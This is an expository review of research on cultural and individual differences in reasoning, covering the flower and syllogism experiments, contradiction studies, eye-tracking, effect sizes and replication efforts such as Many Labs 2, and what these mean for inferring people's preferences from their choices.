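# Cultural and individual diversity in human reasoning and judgments about knowledge: the evidence, its replication, and what it means for inferring preferences

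## What is said to vary between people, and why it matters

Studies of diversity in human reasoning compare how people sort objects, draw conclusions, handle risk and judge whether someone knows something or only believes it. Nisbett and Norenzayan recount in *Culture and Cognition* (2002) that most twentieth-century psychologists assumed the basic processes of thought were the same in every normal human being, and expected cultures to differ only in the beliefs and values those processes work on. Experiments from the late 1990s onward gave reasons to doubt this, though other researchers have since questioned some of those experiments.

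*Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues, tested whether people sort objects by a rule or by overall resemblance. Students at the University of Michigan saw twenty sets of flowers, houses and other objects. In one set, a single flower appeared below two groups of four. Every flower in one group had a short stem and every flower in the other had a long stem. No other feature was common to a whole group, though its members looked alike overall. The single flower had the stem of one group and the general look of the other, so the rule and the resemblance pointed to different groups. When asked which group the object was "most similar to", European Americans followed the rule 69% of the time, Asian Americans 46%, and students of Chinese and Korean background 41%. When other students were asked which group the object "belongs to", those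 from all three backgrounds preferred the rule, at 67% on average, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Culture and systems of thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) proposes that East Asians reason more holistically and Westerners more analytically. Holistic reasoning means attending to context and relationships, grouping by family resemblance and tolerating apparent contradiction, while analytic reasoning means attending to a focal object, sorting it by rules and applying formal logic. The answers about similarity fit this theory, but changing two or three words in the question removed all or nearly all of the gap between the groups, so it is unclear exactly what had differed.

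### Four meanings of "diversity in reasoning"

The simplest claim is that people give different answers on a task. Answers are all that an experimenter observes directly, and they are weak evidence of deeper differences because they depend on how participants understand the task (construal). A task that asks which items are "most similar", for example, leaves open in what respect. A student who counts shared features and a student who looks for one defining feature may both correctly answer the question as they understood it. Baumard and Sperber (2010) argue in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* that results in economic games, in which players divide or contribute money, may vary across societies because people interpret the situation differently, and not because of deep psychological differences. Matching answers are also weak evidence that people reason alike, since two people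 can reach the same answer in different ways.

A strategy is the procedure a person uses to get from a problem to an answer. To study strategies, Norenzayan and colleagues compared problems in which a rule and an intuition lead to different answers with problems in which they don't conflict. In one experiment, students sorted imaginary animals as coming from Venus or Saturn. East Asian students made more errors than European Americans when a memorised rule conflicted with an animal's likeness to one they had already seen. Among students who had no rule and worked from memory alone, every cultural group did equally well. The researchers took this to mean that everyone can both follow rules and judge by likeness, but that the groups differ in which strategy they prefer. However, the researchers had chosen students of similar ability, so the equal performance was partly a result of how they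 selected the sample.

Competence is a person's reasoning ability, while performance is what the person does on a given occasion, including any lapses and misreadings. Stich, in *Cognitive pluralism*, grants that different people try different strategies first, but notes that this is compatible with everyone sharing the same psychology. A difference in competence, which is much harder to show, would mean that people revise their beliefs by substantially different principles. Norenzayan and colleagues repeat a well-known case from Sylvia Scribner's work in the 1970s with the Kpelle of West Africa. A Kpelle man was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. He replied that he did not know the man and had never laid eyes on him. His answer alone doesn't show whether he was unable to draw the conclusion or declined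 to vouch for a stranger. If he declined, he was reasoning competently from a premise of his own, that one should not speak about people one has not met. The flower task is evidence against a gap in competence, since the East Asian students readily used the rule once the question was about belonging.

People may also hold different standards for what counts as good reasoning or as knowledge. Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *Which should you use, intuition or logic?*, had 80 undergraduates in Canada read about a manager who either followed a hunch against a company rule or followed the rule against the hunch. European Canadians and East Asian Canadians agreed that the manager who followed the hunch was less logical. However, the East Asian Canadians judged that manager more reasonable, while the European Canadians rated both about equally reasonable. This is what we would expect if the two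 groups had different standards. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had only 33 East Asian Canadians, divided between the two versions of the story. Standards also vary within one person. Oktar and Lombrozo argue in *You Should Really Think This Through* that people's norms about how to decide differ by domain, so that deliberation can seem out of place in choosing a romantic partner. We also can't infer how people decide from their standards alone, since many people admire careful analysis but decide by intuition.

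Judgments about knowledge also belong under standards. An epistemic intuition is a spontaneous judgment about whether someone in a described case knows something, or is justified in believing it. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) took Nisbett's work as a sign that cultures differ in how people form beliefs. They saw that it left open whether cultures also differ in what people call knowledge, so they ran their own surveys. Even if surveys show that two cultures hold different standards, it takes argument to settle whether those standards are equally good. Stich separates the claim that standards differ from the claim that they are equally good, and by his account most philosophers think there is only one good way of reasoning, or a small cluster of similar ones.

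### What turns on it

An interpreter has to infer a person's beliefs and desires from what the person says and does. A woman who looks at a black sky and leaves her umbrella at home may think rain unlikely, or may like getting wet, or may expect rain and want to stay dry but fail to connect the two. If an interpreter allows explanations of that last kind without limit, any behaviour fits any set of beliefs and desires. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter limits them by assigning beliefs and desires that make the person largely rational and right by the interpreter's own standards. Some philosophers go further and hold that a creature which did not reason roughly as we do could not count as having beliefs at all. If they are right, there is a limit to how much reasoning can vary, and no experiment could find variation beyond it. Stich lists W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960)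 as an important argument of this kind, and in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) he argues against the idea that widespread irrationality is conceptually impossible. Different answers on a task do little to settle the dispute, because a charitable interpreter will look for a reading on which the odd answer makes sense, as with the Kpelle man. Differences in competence would bear on it directly. If people also differ in their standards, the interpreter has to decide whose standards to use.

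The same gap is a practical problem for preference inference, which means working out what a person wants from observed choices, statements or comparisons. An economist inferring preferences from purchases, or a machine inferring them from a user's picks between two options, needs a rationality model, an assumed link from a person's preferences and beliefs to their choices, including their errors. Suppose a man turns down a coin toss that would win him $110 or lose him $100. Under a model without errors, losing $100 matters more to him than gaining $110. Under a model in which people exaggerate losses at the moment of choice, he may have turned down something he wanted. His refusal fits both models. Using one model for everyone assumes that people differ in what they want but not in how their wants lead to choices. Even a model that allows for mistakes often has a single consistency parameter,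 a number for how reliably people pick the option they value more. Differences in strategy challenge this assumption most directly, because strategy is part of the link between preferences and choices. Unused competence matters less. Differences in standards matter when an analyst wants to correct for error, because treating gut choices as mistakes overrides the standards of a person who endorses going with the gut.

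### How far apart two groups are

Whether to fit one model for everyone, one per culture or one per person depends on how much group averages differ (between-group variation) compared with how much members of the same group differ from each other (within-group variation). The usual measure is the standardized difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (the typical spread of individuals around their own group's average).

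If one group averages 55 on a test and an equally large group averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, then *d* = (55 − 50)/10 = 0.5. The difference between the scores of a random member of each group averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14. If the scores follow the bell curve, the member of the higher-scoring group scores higher about 64% of the time. Each group's average lies 2.5 points from the overall average of 52.5, so the between-group variance is 2.5² = 6.25. The within-group variance is 100, so the between-group share of the total variance is 6.25/106.25, or about 6%. For two equal groups, this share is *d*²/(*d*² + 4).

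| *d* | Random member of the higher group scores above random member of the lower | Overlap of the two distributions | Share of variance due to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 80% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 69% | 14% |
| 1.3 | 82% | 52% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 32% | 50% |

Group differences of this size help only a little in inferring an individual's preferences. At *d* = 0.5, knowing a person's group reduces the typical error of a guess about that person's score by only about 3%. Group differences matter more at the extremes. With the same *d*, about 7% of the higher-scoring group score above 70, compared with about 2% of the lower-scoring group.

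Buchtel and Norenzayan also had 58 Korean and 76 American students rank ten traits by their importance for success, and the Koreans put "intuitive" ahead of "logical". The *d* between the countries, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.6 for the rank of "logical" and only about 0.2 for the rank of "intuitive". The two groups therefore differed much more in how they valued logic than in how they valued intuition, which the Korean ranking alone doesn't show.

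Scores on a short test contain noise because people guess and their attention wanders. In all such figures, this noise counts as within-group variation, so *d* understates the underlying difference between groups, and individuals look more varied than they are.

### Whether a finding will hold, and for whom

The flower result comes from 18 students in each group. The difference between European Americans and East Asians, calculated from the published test statistics, was large (*d* of roughly 1.3), but with so few students the 95% confidence interval runs from a little over 0.5 to about 2.

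Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. "Detect" normally means getting a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. With 18 people per group and a true *d* of 0.5, power is about 30%. Reaching the customary 80% takes about 64 people per group, or nearly 400 if the true *d* is 0.2. Small studies therefore often miss real differences. The "belongs to" question had about 34 students per group, which gives only about an even chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5, so the lack of a clear gap is poor evidence that there was none. Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 18 per group, only an observed *d* of about 0.68 or more passes the 5% threshold, so if the true *d* is 0.5, every study that detects the difference overstates it. When journals prefer positive results, published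 differences will be too large on average.

The remedy is replication, which can be direct or conceptual. A direct replication repeats a study with the same materials and procedure, for instance the same twenty sets of drawings with new students. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different materials or a different design, as the task with the Venus and Saturn animals does for the claim about rules and resemblance. When a direct replication with high statistical power fails, the original result was probably a fluke or depended on something local to that sample. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because the new task may simply measure something else. A successful one extends the claim to new conditions, but a researcher who tries many tasks and publishes only the ones that work can report a string of successes even when there is no real effect. The distinction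 between the two forms is less clear in comparisons across cultures, because translation changes the materials and even identical drawings may mean something different to a new population.

Who takes part in a study matters as much as how many people do. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies WEIRD. They cite Jeffrey Arnett's count of participants in the leading journals of six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007: 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Henrich and colleagues argue that this narrow sampling is a problem because people vary considerably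 in many of the areas they reviewed, and WEIRD participants are often outliers. Even the strength of a simple visual illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, varied across the societies tested in the 1960s.

They expect people everywhere to share a great deal of basic cognition, but they argue that psychologists cannot yet tell which parts are shared and which vary. They take no position on whether the differences they list come from culture, environment or genes.

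The same complaint applies to much of the work that compares cultures. The East Asians in the flower task were undergraduates at an American university who took the test in English, and most of the other comparisons described above were also between groups of students. Such samples can show that some people differ from others, but not how large the difference is between countries. Weinberg and colleagues nonetheless concluded from Nisbett's research that over a billion people reason in ways very different from "ours".

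## Laboratory comparisons of East Asian and Western reasoning

### The theory behind the experiments

The theory that East Asians reason more holistically and Westerners more analytically starts with a contrast between ancient China and Greece. According to *Culture and systems of thought*, people in ancient China had fixed obligations to family, village and emperor, while Greeks had more freedom to pursue their own aims and argue in public. Richard Nisbett and his collaborators think these social differences persist and affect how people reason today.

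They propose a chain of causes. People with many obligations learn to watch their surroundings, while people with fewer can concentrate on a single object and what they want from it. What people watch then shapes their tacit theories of the world. Those used to watching their surroundings come to see a continuous, changing world in which each event depends on many others, while those used to watching objects come to see separate things with fixed properties that obey rules. These theories affect what seems worth knowing, and people get better at whichever kind of thinking they practise. Social life can also affect reasoning more directly. People who argue in public need rules of debate, including the rule that a statement and its denial can't both be true, while people who value harmony look for a middle way.

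Nisbett and his collaborators concede that nobody yet knows exactly how each step in their theory leads to the next. Laboratory experiments test only the final claim, that people from the two regions now reason differently. The predictions are still bold, because the theory's proponents claim that many of the differences are very large and that some are differences of kind.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier disputes this history in *Cross-cultural differences in argumentation* (2009), arguing that the ancient Chinese were skilled arguers and that debate was common throughout Chinese and Japanese history. In one of his examples, a Chinese anecdote from the 3rd century BC, a servant refuses to kill himself for his master's sake, since people serve others for gain and dying is no gain. When an acquaintance asks how he can face other people now, the servant asks whether he could face them if he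 were dead. Nisbett and his collaborators acknowledge a period of debate among Chinese philosophers but hold that no tradition of free public debate grew out of it. If Mercier is right, the proposed origin of the two styles is doubtful, but modern students could still differ for other reasons.

### Sorting by a rule or by resemblance

In the Venus and Saturn task, Norenzayan and colleagues had some students memorise a rule. An animal was from Venus if it had at least three of five features (a curly tail, hooves, antennae for ears, a mouth instead of a snout, and a long neck), and from Saturn if it had fewer. Students practised on ten animals, four times each, and learned after every answer whether they were right. They then sorted twenty new animals without feedback. Half of these differed from a practised animal only in something irrelevant, such as whether the head pointed up or down. The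 other half differed in one of the five features. Every Venus animal had exactly three of the features and every Saturn animal exactly two, so changing one feature changed the correct answer. For example, an animal that looked like a familiar Venus animal but had ordinary ears instead of antennae was from Saturn.

The East Asians' higher error rate on these misleading animals is based on very few people, since only 28 East Asians took part and some of them were in the comparison condition without a rule.

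The groups' equal performance in the comparison condition is also limited evidence that they were equally able. Students in that condition worked from memory and still got about 40% of the animals wrong in the last round of practice, while guessing would have got 50% wrong. With scores this close to guessing, a difference in ability would be hard to detect.

The flower task has a different problem. Its "rule" and "resemblance" answers were closer together than those labels suggest. Each drawing had four features, and each feature came in two forms, written here as 0 and 1 with stem length first. One group of flowers was 0000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, and the other was 1111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. The flower to be placed might be 0111. Its stem matches the first group, and its other three features have the forms most common in the second. It shares an average of 1.75 features with members of the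 first group and 2.25 with members of the second, a difference of only half a feature in favor of the resemblance answer. A student who gave extra weight to the stem, because it was the only feature that never varied within a group, could therefore reach the "rule" answer while still judging by similarity.

Norenzayan and colleagues had expected East Asians to use the rule less under both questions, but the prediction failed for the "belongs to" question. European Americans chose the rule equally often for both questions, while East Asians' answers depended on the question. This could mean that East Asians prefer resemblance when the task allows it, or that they drew a sharper distinction between being similar and belonging.

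### Judging arguments

Norenzayan and colleagues also compared how students react to arguments when logic and intuition conflict. In one experiment, 92 European American, 74 Asian American and 93 Korean students rated arguments from 0 (very unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing). One argument was that all birds have an ulnar artery, and therefore all eagles do. Another replaced eagles with penguins. The two arguments are equally valid because eagles and penguins are both birds, but penguins are less typical birds.

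Half of the students began with ten arguments that had typical conclusions, and the other half with ten that had atypical ones. Koreans who began with the typical conclusions were much more convinced than Koreans who began with the atypical ones (*d* of about 1.2, calculated from the published test statistics). Among European Americans the difference was small, at about 0.2, and could have been due to chance. The students then switched to the other ten arguments. Once they had seen both kinds, European Americans favoured typical conclusions as much as Koreans did. So the two groups differed in whether they used typicality before the experiment drew attention to it.

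The instructions asked how convincing each argument was and did not mention logic, so someone who knows that both arguments are valid may still find the one about eagles more convincing. In a second experiment, students had to assume that the premises were true and decide only whether the conclusion followed, which removed this ambiguity. For example, they had to decide whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises that all things made of plants are good for the health and that cigarettes are made of plants. It does follow, though the conclusion is absurd. People tend to reject valid arguments like this one and to accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe, which psychologists call belief bias.

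The participants were 99 students at Yonsei University in Seoul and 87 European Americans at the University of Michigan. They judged sixteen arguments with everyday content and then eight abstract ones, which used letters and unfamiliar foreign words.

| Type of argument | Koreans answering "valid" | European Americans answering "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 87% | 92% |
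| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 63% | 77% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 18% | 27% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% | 16% |
| Valid, abstract | 78% | 85% |
| Invalid, abstract | 29% | 40% |

Norenzayan and colleagues found that when an argument was valid, an unbelievable conclusion reduced acceptance by 24 percentage points among Koreans and 15 among European Americans. They concluded that Koreans are less inclined to separate an argument's form from its content. The two groups distinguished valid from invalid abstract arguments equally well, so the researchers did not think Koreans were worse at logic. When an argument was invalid, though, believability made no more difference to Koreans than to European Americans. The researchers suggested this was because Koreans found some of the believable conclusions less believable than Americans did.

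Unsworth and Medin (2005), in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?*, reanalysed the data, which Norenzayan had given them, and reached the opposite conclusion. As the table shows, Koreans were less willing to answer "valid" to every type of argument. This caution lowers accuracy on valid arguments and raises it on invalid ones, so looking at valid arguments alone is misleading. When Unsworth and Medin averaged accuracy over both, the groups were close in every condition. With unbelievable conclusions, where the theory predicts Koreans should do worst, Koreans were right 77% of the time and European Americans 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .12).

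A student with a strong belief bias might accept too many believable conclusions and too few unbelievable ones and still be right as often as anyone else within each set, so equal accuracy doesn't rule out a difference in bias. We can check for one with signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgments that Unsworth and Medin also used. In this model, the student forms an impression of how sound each argument is and answers "valid" if the impression passes a threshold. Belief bias lowers the threshold when the conclusion is believable. From the unrounded percentages, we calculate that the threshold moved by nearly the same amount in both groups, about 0.59 standard deviations for Koreans and 0.53 for European Americans. The gap in percentages looked larger because European Americans already accepted 92% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, which left little room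 for belief to raise the figure.

This calculation assumes that impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and it uses group averages, although individual answers would be better. Still, its result matches Unsworth and Medin's conclusion that the data contain no good evidence of a cultural difference in belief bias. The remaining difference is the Koreans' reluctance to call arguments valid, and Unsworth and Medin say the reason is unclear.

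### Handling contradiction

Peng and Nisbett (1999) argued in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* that Chinese people tend to look for some truth on both sides of an apparent contradiction, while Americans try to decide which side is right. Peng and Nisbett called the first approach dialectical thinking.

The studies began with proverbs, some of which contain an apparent contradiction ("Too humble is half proud") and some of which do not ("One against all is certain to fall"). About 12% of the proverbs in a Chinese collection contained such a contradiction, compared with fewer than 3% in an American one. The collections were a dictionary of idioms from Taipei and an American dictionary of cultural literacy, so the difference may reflect what the compilers were looking for. Among students at Michigan, Americans preferred American proverbs without contradictions, and Chinese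 students preferred Chinese proverbs with them.

Familiarity with the proverbs could explain this, so Peng and Nisbett gave Yiddish proverbs to 32 Chinese and 34 non-Jewish white American graduate students. The Chinese students again rated the contradictory proverbs higher than the Americans did, while the groups rated the other proverbs about equally. But in *Proverb preferences across cultures* (2006), Friedman, Chen and Vaid used Peng and Nisbett's proverbs along with a new set and found no cultural difference in preference for contradiction. Both Chinese and American participants preferred Peng and Nisbett's contradictory proverbs and found them more poetic. People may therefore like such proverbs more for their phrasing than because of any view about contradiction.

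The same 66 graduate students wrote about two everyday conflicts. In one, the grown daughters of three mothers reject many of the values they were raised with. Students explained how this had happened and what the women should do. Coders counted an answer as dialectical if it considered both sides and tried to reconcile them, for instance by saying that mothers and daughters had both failed to understand each other. By this standard, 72% of the Chinese answers and 26% of the American answers were dialectical. The other conflict was about college students who felt that tests and grades had spoiled the fun of learning, and there about half of the Chinese answers and 12% of the American answers were dialectical.

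These differences are large, but it isn't clear that they concern reasoning about contradiction. A disagreement between a mother and daughter is not a logical contradiction. Someone who accepts every law of logic may still advise them to compromise because they think families should stay on good terms.

Peng and Nisbett's next task was closer to logic. The same students compared two arguments against Aristotle's belief that heavier bodies fall faster, and two arguments for the existence of God. Galileo's argument against Aristotle was that if a heavy body is joined to a light one, the pair should fall faster than the heavy body alone, because it weighs more, but also slower, because the light body holds the heavy one back. Both can't be true, so Aristotle's belief is false. The other argument, the dialectical one, was that Aristotle ignored conditions such as wind, which affect how things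 fall. For each pair, students said which argument was more persuasive and which they liked more. Out of these four choices, Chinese students picked the dialectical argument 2.22 times on average and Americans 1.56 times (*d* of about 0.6). Both averages are near the midpoint of 2, so many students in each group must have chosen a mixture. The paired arguments also differ in content, and a student could prefer the one about wind because wind does affect how some things fall, such as leaves.

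The last experiment had new participants, 102 students at Michigan and 136 at Beijing University, who rated how strongly they believed brief research reports on a scale from 1 to 9. The reports came in five pairs with opposing findings. In one pair, a survey found that people who live long eat some white meat, such as fish or chicken, while a study suggested that it is much healthier to eat no meat at all. Some students read only one report from each pair, and others read both. American and Chinese students agreed about which report was more plausible. Americans who read both believed the more plausible report more strongly than Americans who read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the more plausible report less, and the less plausible one more, than Chinese students who read only one.

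Both groups made mistakes, as Peng and Nisbett accept. The Americans became more confident in a claim after reading evidence against it, and the Chinese found a weak claim more credible after reading a better-supported rival. Peng and Nisbett also say they intended the reports only to appear to conflict, so that readers could find truth in both. The experiment therefore can't show that anyone accepts a real contradiction. At most, it shows that one group looks harder for a way to reconcile two findings.

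Later studies have cast doubt even on that. *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (Mercier and colleagues, 2015) tested alternative explanations of two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new test of their theory. Eastern and Western participants behaved similarly throughout, without the differences Peng and Nisbett had reported. The paper also mentions earlier failures to replicate their work. In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst examined what people do when someone else contradicts them. He expected people everywhere to give more weight to their own view, because this protects them against deception, and both Japanese and French participants did so. Being contradicted is different from reading about two researchers who disagree, so this result limits Peng and Nisbett's theory more than it refutes their experiment.

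Cultures do seem to differ in how much people accept contradiction in themselves, such as being happy and sad at the same time. UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change* reports this finding from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, of how people in different countries see themselves. But mixed feelings aren't a logical contradiction, and people can recognise them in themselves while judging research reports exactly as others do.

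### Causes, surprises and scenes

The theory also predicts differences in how people explain events. People who focus on objects should look for causes inside them, and should be more prone to the fundamental attribution error, which means attributing a person's behaviour to character and neglecting the situation. People who see many interacting causes should find almost any outcome easier to explain. This should make them less surprised by unexpected events but more prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as inevitable once it has happened.

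Norenzayan and colleagues summarise research that supports these predictions. East Asians were less prone to the fundamental attribution error than Americans, and Incheol Choi and Nisbett (2000) found that East Asians reported less surprise at unexpected events and showed more hindsight bias. Peng and Nisbett add that the difference in explanations extends to the behaviour of animals and physical objects. The lower surprise ratings could come from a habit of giving milder answers on rating scales, but that alone would not explain the greater hindsight bias. The findings also make it harder to rank the two styles, because holistic reasoners are more prone to hindsight bias and analytic reasoners to the attribution error.

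If the theory is right, the two groups should also differ in what they notice. *Culture and systems of thought* describes an experiment by Li-Jun Ji, Peng and Nisbett in which Chinese and American participants watched pairs of figures on a screen. For example, either a medal or a light bulb appeared on the left, followed by either a pointing finger or a coin on the right. Participants judged how strongly the left figure was associated with the right one. The true association ranged from none to the equivalent of a correlation of 0.6. Chinese participants reported stronger associations, and their confidence tracked the true associations better. Letting participants choose the left figure by pressing a button had no effect on the association, but it made Americans more confident and Chinese participants less confident. In another task, participants looked into a box and said when a rod inside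 it was vertical, while a frame around the rod tilted independently. East Asians made more errors than Americans with matched mathematics scores because the frame influenced them more, so the attention to context that helped them in the first task hindered them in this one.

Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett (2001) showed American and Japanese participants animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Americans usually began with the main fish, saying for example that something like a trout was swimming to the right, while Japanese participants usually began with the setting, such as a lake or pond. The two groups mentioned details of the main fish equally often, but Japanese participants made about 70% more statements about the background (60% in a later summary by Nisbett's group). In a memory test, Japanese participants recognised an animal less well when it appeared against a new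 background, but Americans did not.

Chua, Boland and Nisbett (2005), in *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception*, tracked the eyes of American and Chinese graduate students at Michigan, because people's descriptions of a scene depend on what they think is worth mentioning and don't show where they looked. The students saw 36 photographs for three seconds each and rated how much they liked them. Each photograph showed one animal or object, such as a car or boat, against a detailed background. Americans looked at the main object 118 milliseconds sooner on average, and Chinese students looked at the background more often. The two groups' eye movements were similar for the first 300 to 400 milliseconds and then diverged. People have little awareness of how their eyes move, so this result is hard to explain as an attempt to please the experimenter.

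However, the analysis of eye movements included only 21 Americans and 24 Chinese students. The 118-millisecond gap amounts to a *d* of about 0.7, and in samples of this size only a *d* above about 0.6 would have been significant at the 5% level. We should therefore expect the measured gap to overstate the true difference. Chua and colleagues suggest that eye movements explain why Chinese students had more trouble recognising objects against new backgrounds. If so, students who looked more at the background should have had the most trouble. Only two of the eighteen correlations the researchers checked between eye movements and this memory effect came close to significance, and they could not readily interpret either. With so few students they could have missed a moderate link, but their data do not support the explanation.

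Evans, Rotello, Li and Rayner ran a similar experiment with American and Chinese participants (*Scene perception and memory revealed by eye movements and receiver-operating characteristic analyses*, 2009). They found no difference in eye movements between the two groups. A new background made objects harder to recognise, equally so in both groups. Because the two experiments had opposite results, the question remains open, and the first is no longer firm evidence that people from different cultures look at scenes differently.

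### What two groups of students can show

Two groups of students may answer differently for reasons other than the style of thought under study. One possible reason is language, since English was not the first language of most of the East Asians tested at Michigan. Norenzayan and colleagues checked whether weak English could explain the errors with the misleading animals. These errors had almost no correlation with scores on a verbal admissions test (r = −.07), and students who had grown up speaking an East Asian language made no more errors than native English speakers. Weak English is unlikely to explain the gap in similarity judgments about the flowers, because the Asian American students had grown up in the United States and still followed the rule almost as rarely as the East Asians did.

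Testing people in their own language replaces this problem with one of translation. The Koreans in Seoul read materials prepared by back-translation, in which one translator puts the text into Korean, another puts it back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches outright mistakes, but it does less to ensure that "convincing" has the same shade of meaning in both languages, or that students use a scale or answer a yes-or-no question in the same way. The Koreans' reluctance to answer "valid" shows how much such answering habits can matter. Chinese students in the eye-movement study also gave the photographs higher ratings than Americans did.

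Schooling is harder to separate from culture. Norenzayan and colleagues mention that Western classrooms stress critical thinking while Chinese ones rely more on learning from experience, and *Culture and systems of thought* cites research in which even brief instruction changed how adults reason. A difference between students in Seoul and Michigan might therefore come from a few years of teaching rather than a way of life thousands of years old. The Koreans in the syllogism experiment were also older than the Americans (23 on average, compared with 19) and more often men (72%, compared with 40%). Since women in these experiments relied on intuition somewhat more than men did, the sex imbalance would have tended to hide the predicted difference, but the age gap could have hidden or exaggerated it.

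Including Asian Americans made it possible to test whether upbringing in the United States matters. If it does, they should resemble European Americans more than East Asians do. They matched European Americans on the animals and fell between the other groups on the flowers and on the eagle and penguin arguments. Norenzayan and colleagues take this as a sign that people acquire these habits from the society around them. The results don't show which part of that society is responsible. Answering that requires groups that differ in fewer ways, such as neighbouring communities with different kinds of farming.

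Several results suggest that people prefer one strategy rather than lack the other. East Asians readily used the rule in the "belongs to" version of the flower task, Koreans matched Americans on abstract arguments, and European Americans relied on typicality once they had seen typical and atypical conclusions together. People who lacked a strategy could not take it up so easily when the task changed. Mercier, a critic of the theory, argues in *On the universality of argumentative reasoning* that people in both populations can easily think holistically or analytically, depending on the context. This is close to Norenzayan and colleagues' own reading. The two sides disagree mainly about whether East Asians and Westerners have different habits when nothing in the task favours one approach.

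Even reliable group differences in such habits on several tasks would not show that individuals have a general style of thought. If they did, people who choose contradictory proverbs would also tend to seek compromise in a family quarrel. Peng and Nisbett gave both tasks to the same 66 students, so they could have made a first check of this, but they reported only comparisons between the two groups.

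## Multi-site replications and comparisons within one country

Most of the experiments comparing East Asian and Western reasoning tested a few dozen students per group at one or two universities. Larger projects have since repeated some of them at many sites. Other researchers have looked for similar differences between neighbouring communities that share a country and a language, which removes many rival explanations.

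### Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. The researchers divided the experiments into two half-hour sets, so each experiment ran in about half of the samples. Reviewers approved the procedures before data collection, and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose analyses based on the results.

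Fifteen of the 28 experiments gave a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect fell from *d* = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Two of the failures concerned reasoning and choice. In the original reasoning study, 41 people solved more logic problems when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think harder. The font made no difference among 2,580 people tested in English in laboratories. In the original choice study, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When they were certain to get their choice, 35% preferred the kiss, compared with 70% when the chance was only 1%. Among 7,218 people in the replication, the figures were 51% and 47%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

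When an effect fails to replicate, its defenders often argue that it exists only in some populations. Klein and colleagues tested this by estimating how much each effect varied between samples beyond chance. One of their measures, tau, is the standard deviation of the true effect across samples. If an effect averages 0.6 and tau is 0.1 on the same scale, about 95% of samples have a true effect between 0.4 and 0.8. Tau was above 0.2 for only one of the 28 effects and around 0.1 for eight others. The variation was mostly in large effects. Only one effect that averaged close to zero varied significantly, so most of the failures were not due to the effect existing in some places but not others.

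However, the main result for each experiment pools everyone regardless of culture, even though four of the original studies were about cultural differences. This can be misleading. For example, Huang, Tse and Cho asked people in the United States and Hong Kong to mark on a map of a fictional city where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans put the rich person further north, while people in Hong Kong put the rich person further south. The replication's pooled effect was *d* = 0.40 in favour of the north, which describes neither group. Klein and colleagues also compared the original populations directly and found the same reversal, with *d* = 1.03 among Americans and −0.55 in Hong Kong.

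This cultural difference replicated well, but it isn't a difference in reasoning. Wealth in Hong Kong is concentrated in the south, while in American cities it is more often in the north. Wherever they were from, participants who said the rich lived in the north of their hometown tended to place the fictional rich person in the north too (*d* = 0.99). People in both places seem to have generalised from the city they knew.

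The flower task of Norenzayan and colleagues was also among the 28. In the original experiment, the question's wording affected only students of Asian background, so Western samples should show hardly any effect. Since most participants were Western, a small average effect would be compatible with a large cultural difference, while a large average effect would be hard to reconcile with the original result.

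Miyamoto and Kitayama (2002) reported that Americans were more prone than Japanese participants to correspondence bias, a form of the fundamental attribution error in which people assume that an essay shows what its writer really believes. The replication mainly tested whether the bias exists at all. It does, and the pooled effect among 7,197 people was very large (*d* = 1.82). This makes it unlikely that the bias is peculiar to Americans, but the pooled figure doesn't show whether Americans are more prone to it.

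The framing experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) tests whether people choose differently when the same decision is presented in another way. It was not about culture, and the replication teams adapted the goods and prices to each country. The pooled result is therefore evidence only about whether framing affects choices, not about whether one population is more susceptible to it.

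Klein and colleagues looked for cultural variation in all 28 effects. They scored each country on the five parts of the WEIRD label, split the countries at the average score, and compared the two halves. They found little difference overall, but three effects still differed after they corrected for the number of tests, including those in the map task and the flower task.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that this comparison was too weak to settle much. About 39% of participants were in the United States, and the samples elsewhere came mostly from universities, where people may resemble American students more than their own compatriots. The split also grouped countries oddly. Chile counted as WEIRD, along with Germany and Sweden, but Costa Rica and Uruguay did not, and South Africa was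 grouped with China and India. A result for the "less WEIRD" half therefore cannot be taken as a result for East Asia. Only ten of the 125 samples came from China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan, and none came from Korea. About half of the effects also did not replicate, and no grouping of countries could reveal variation in an effect that is absent everywhere.

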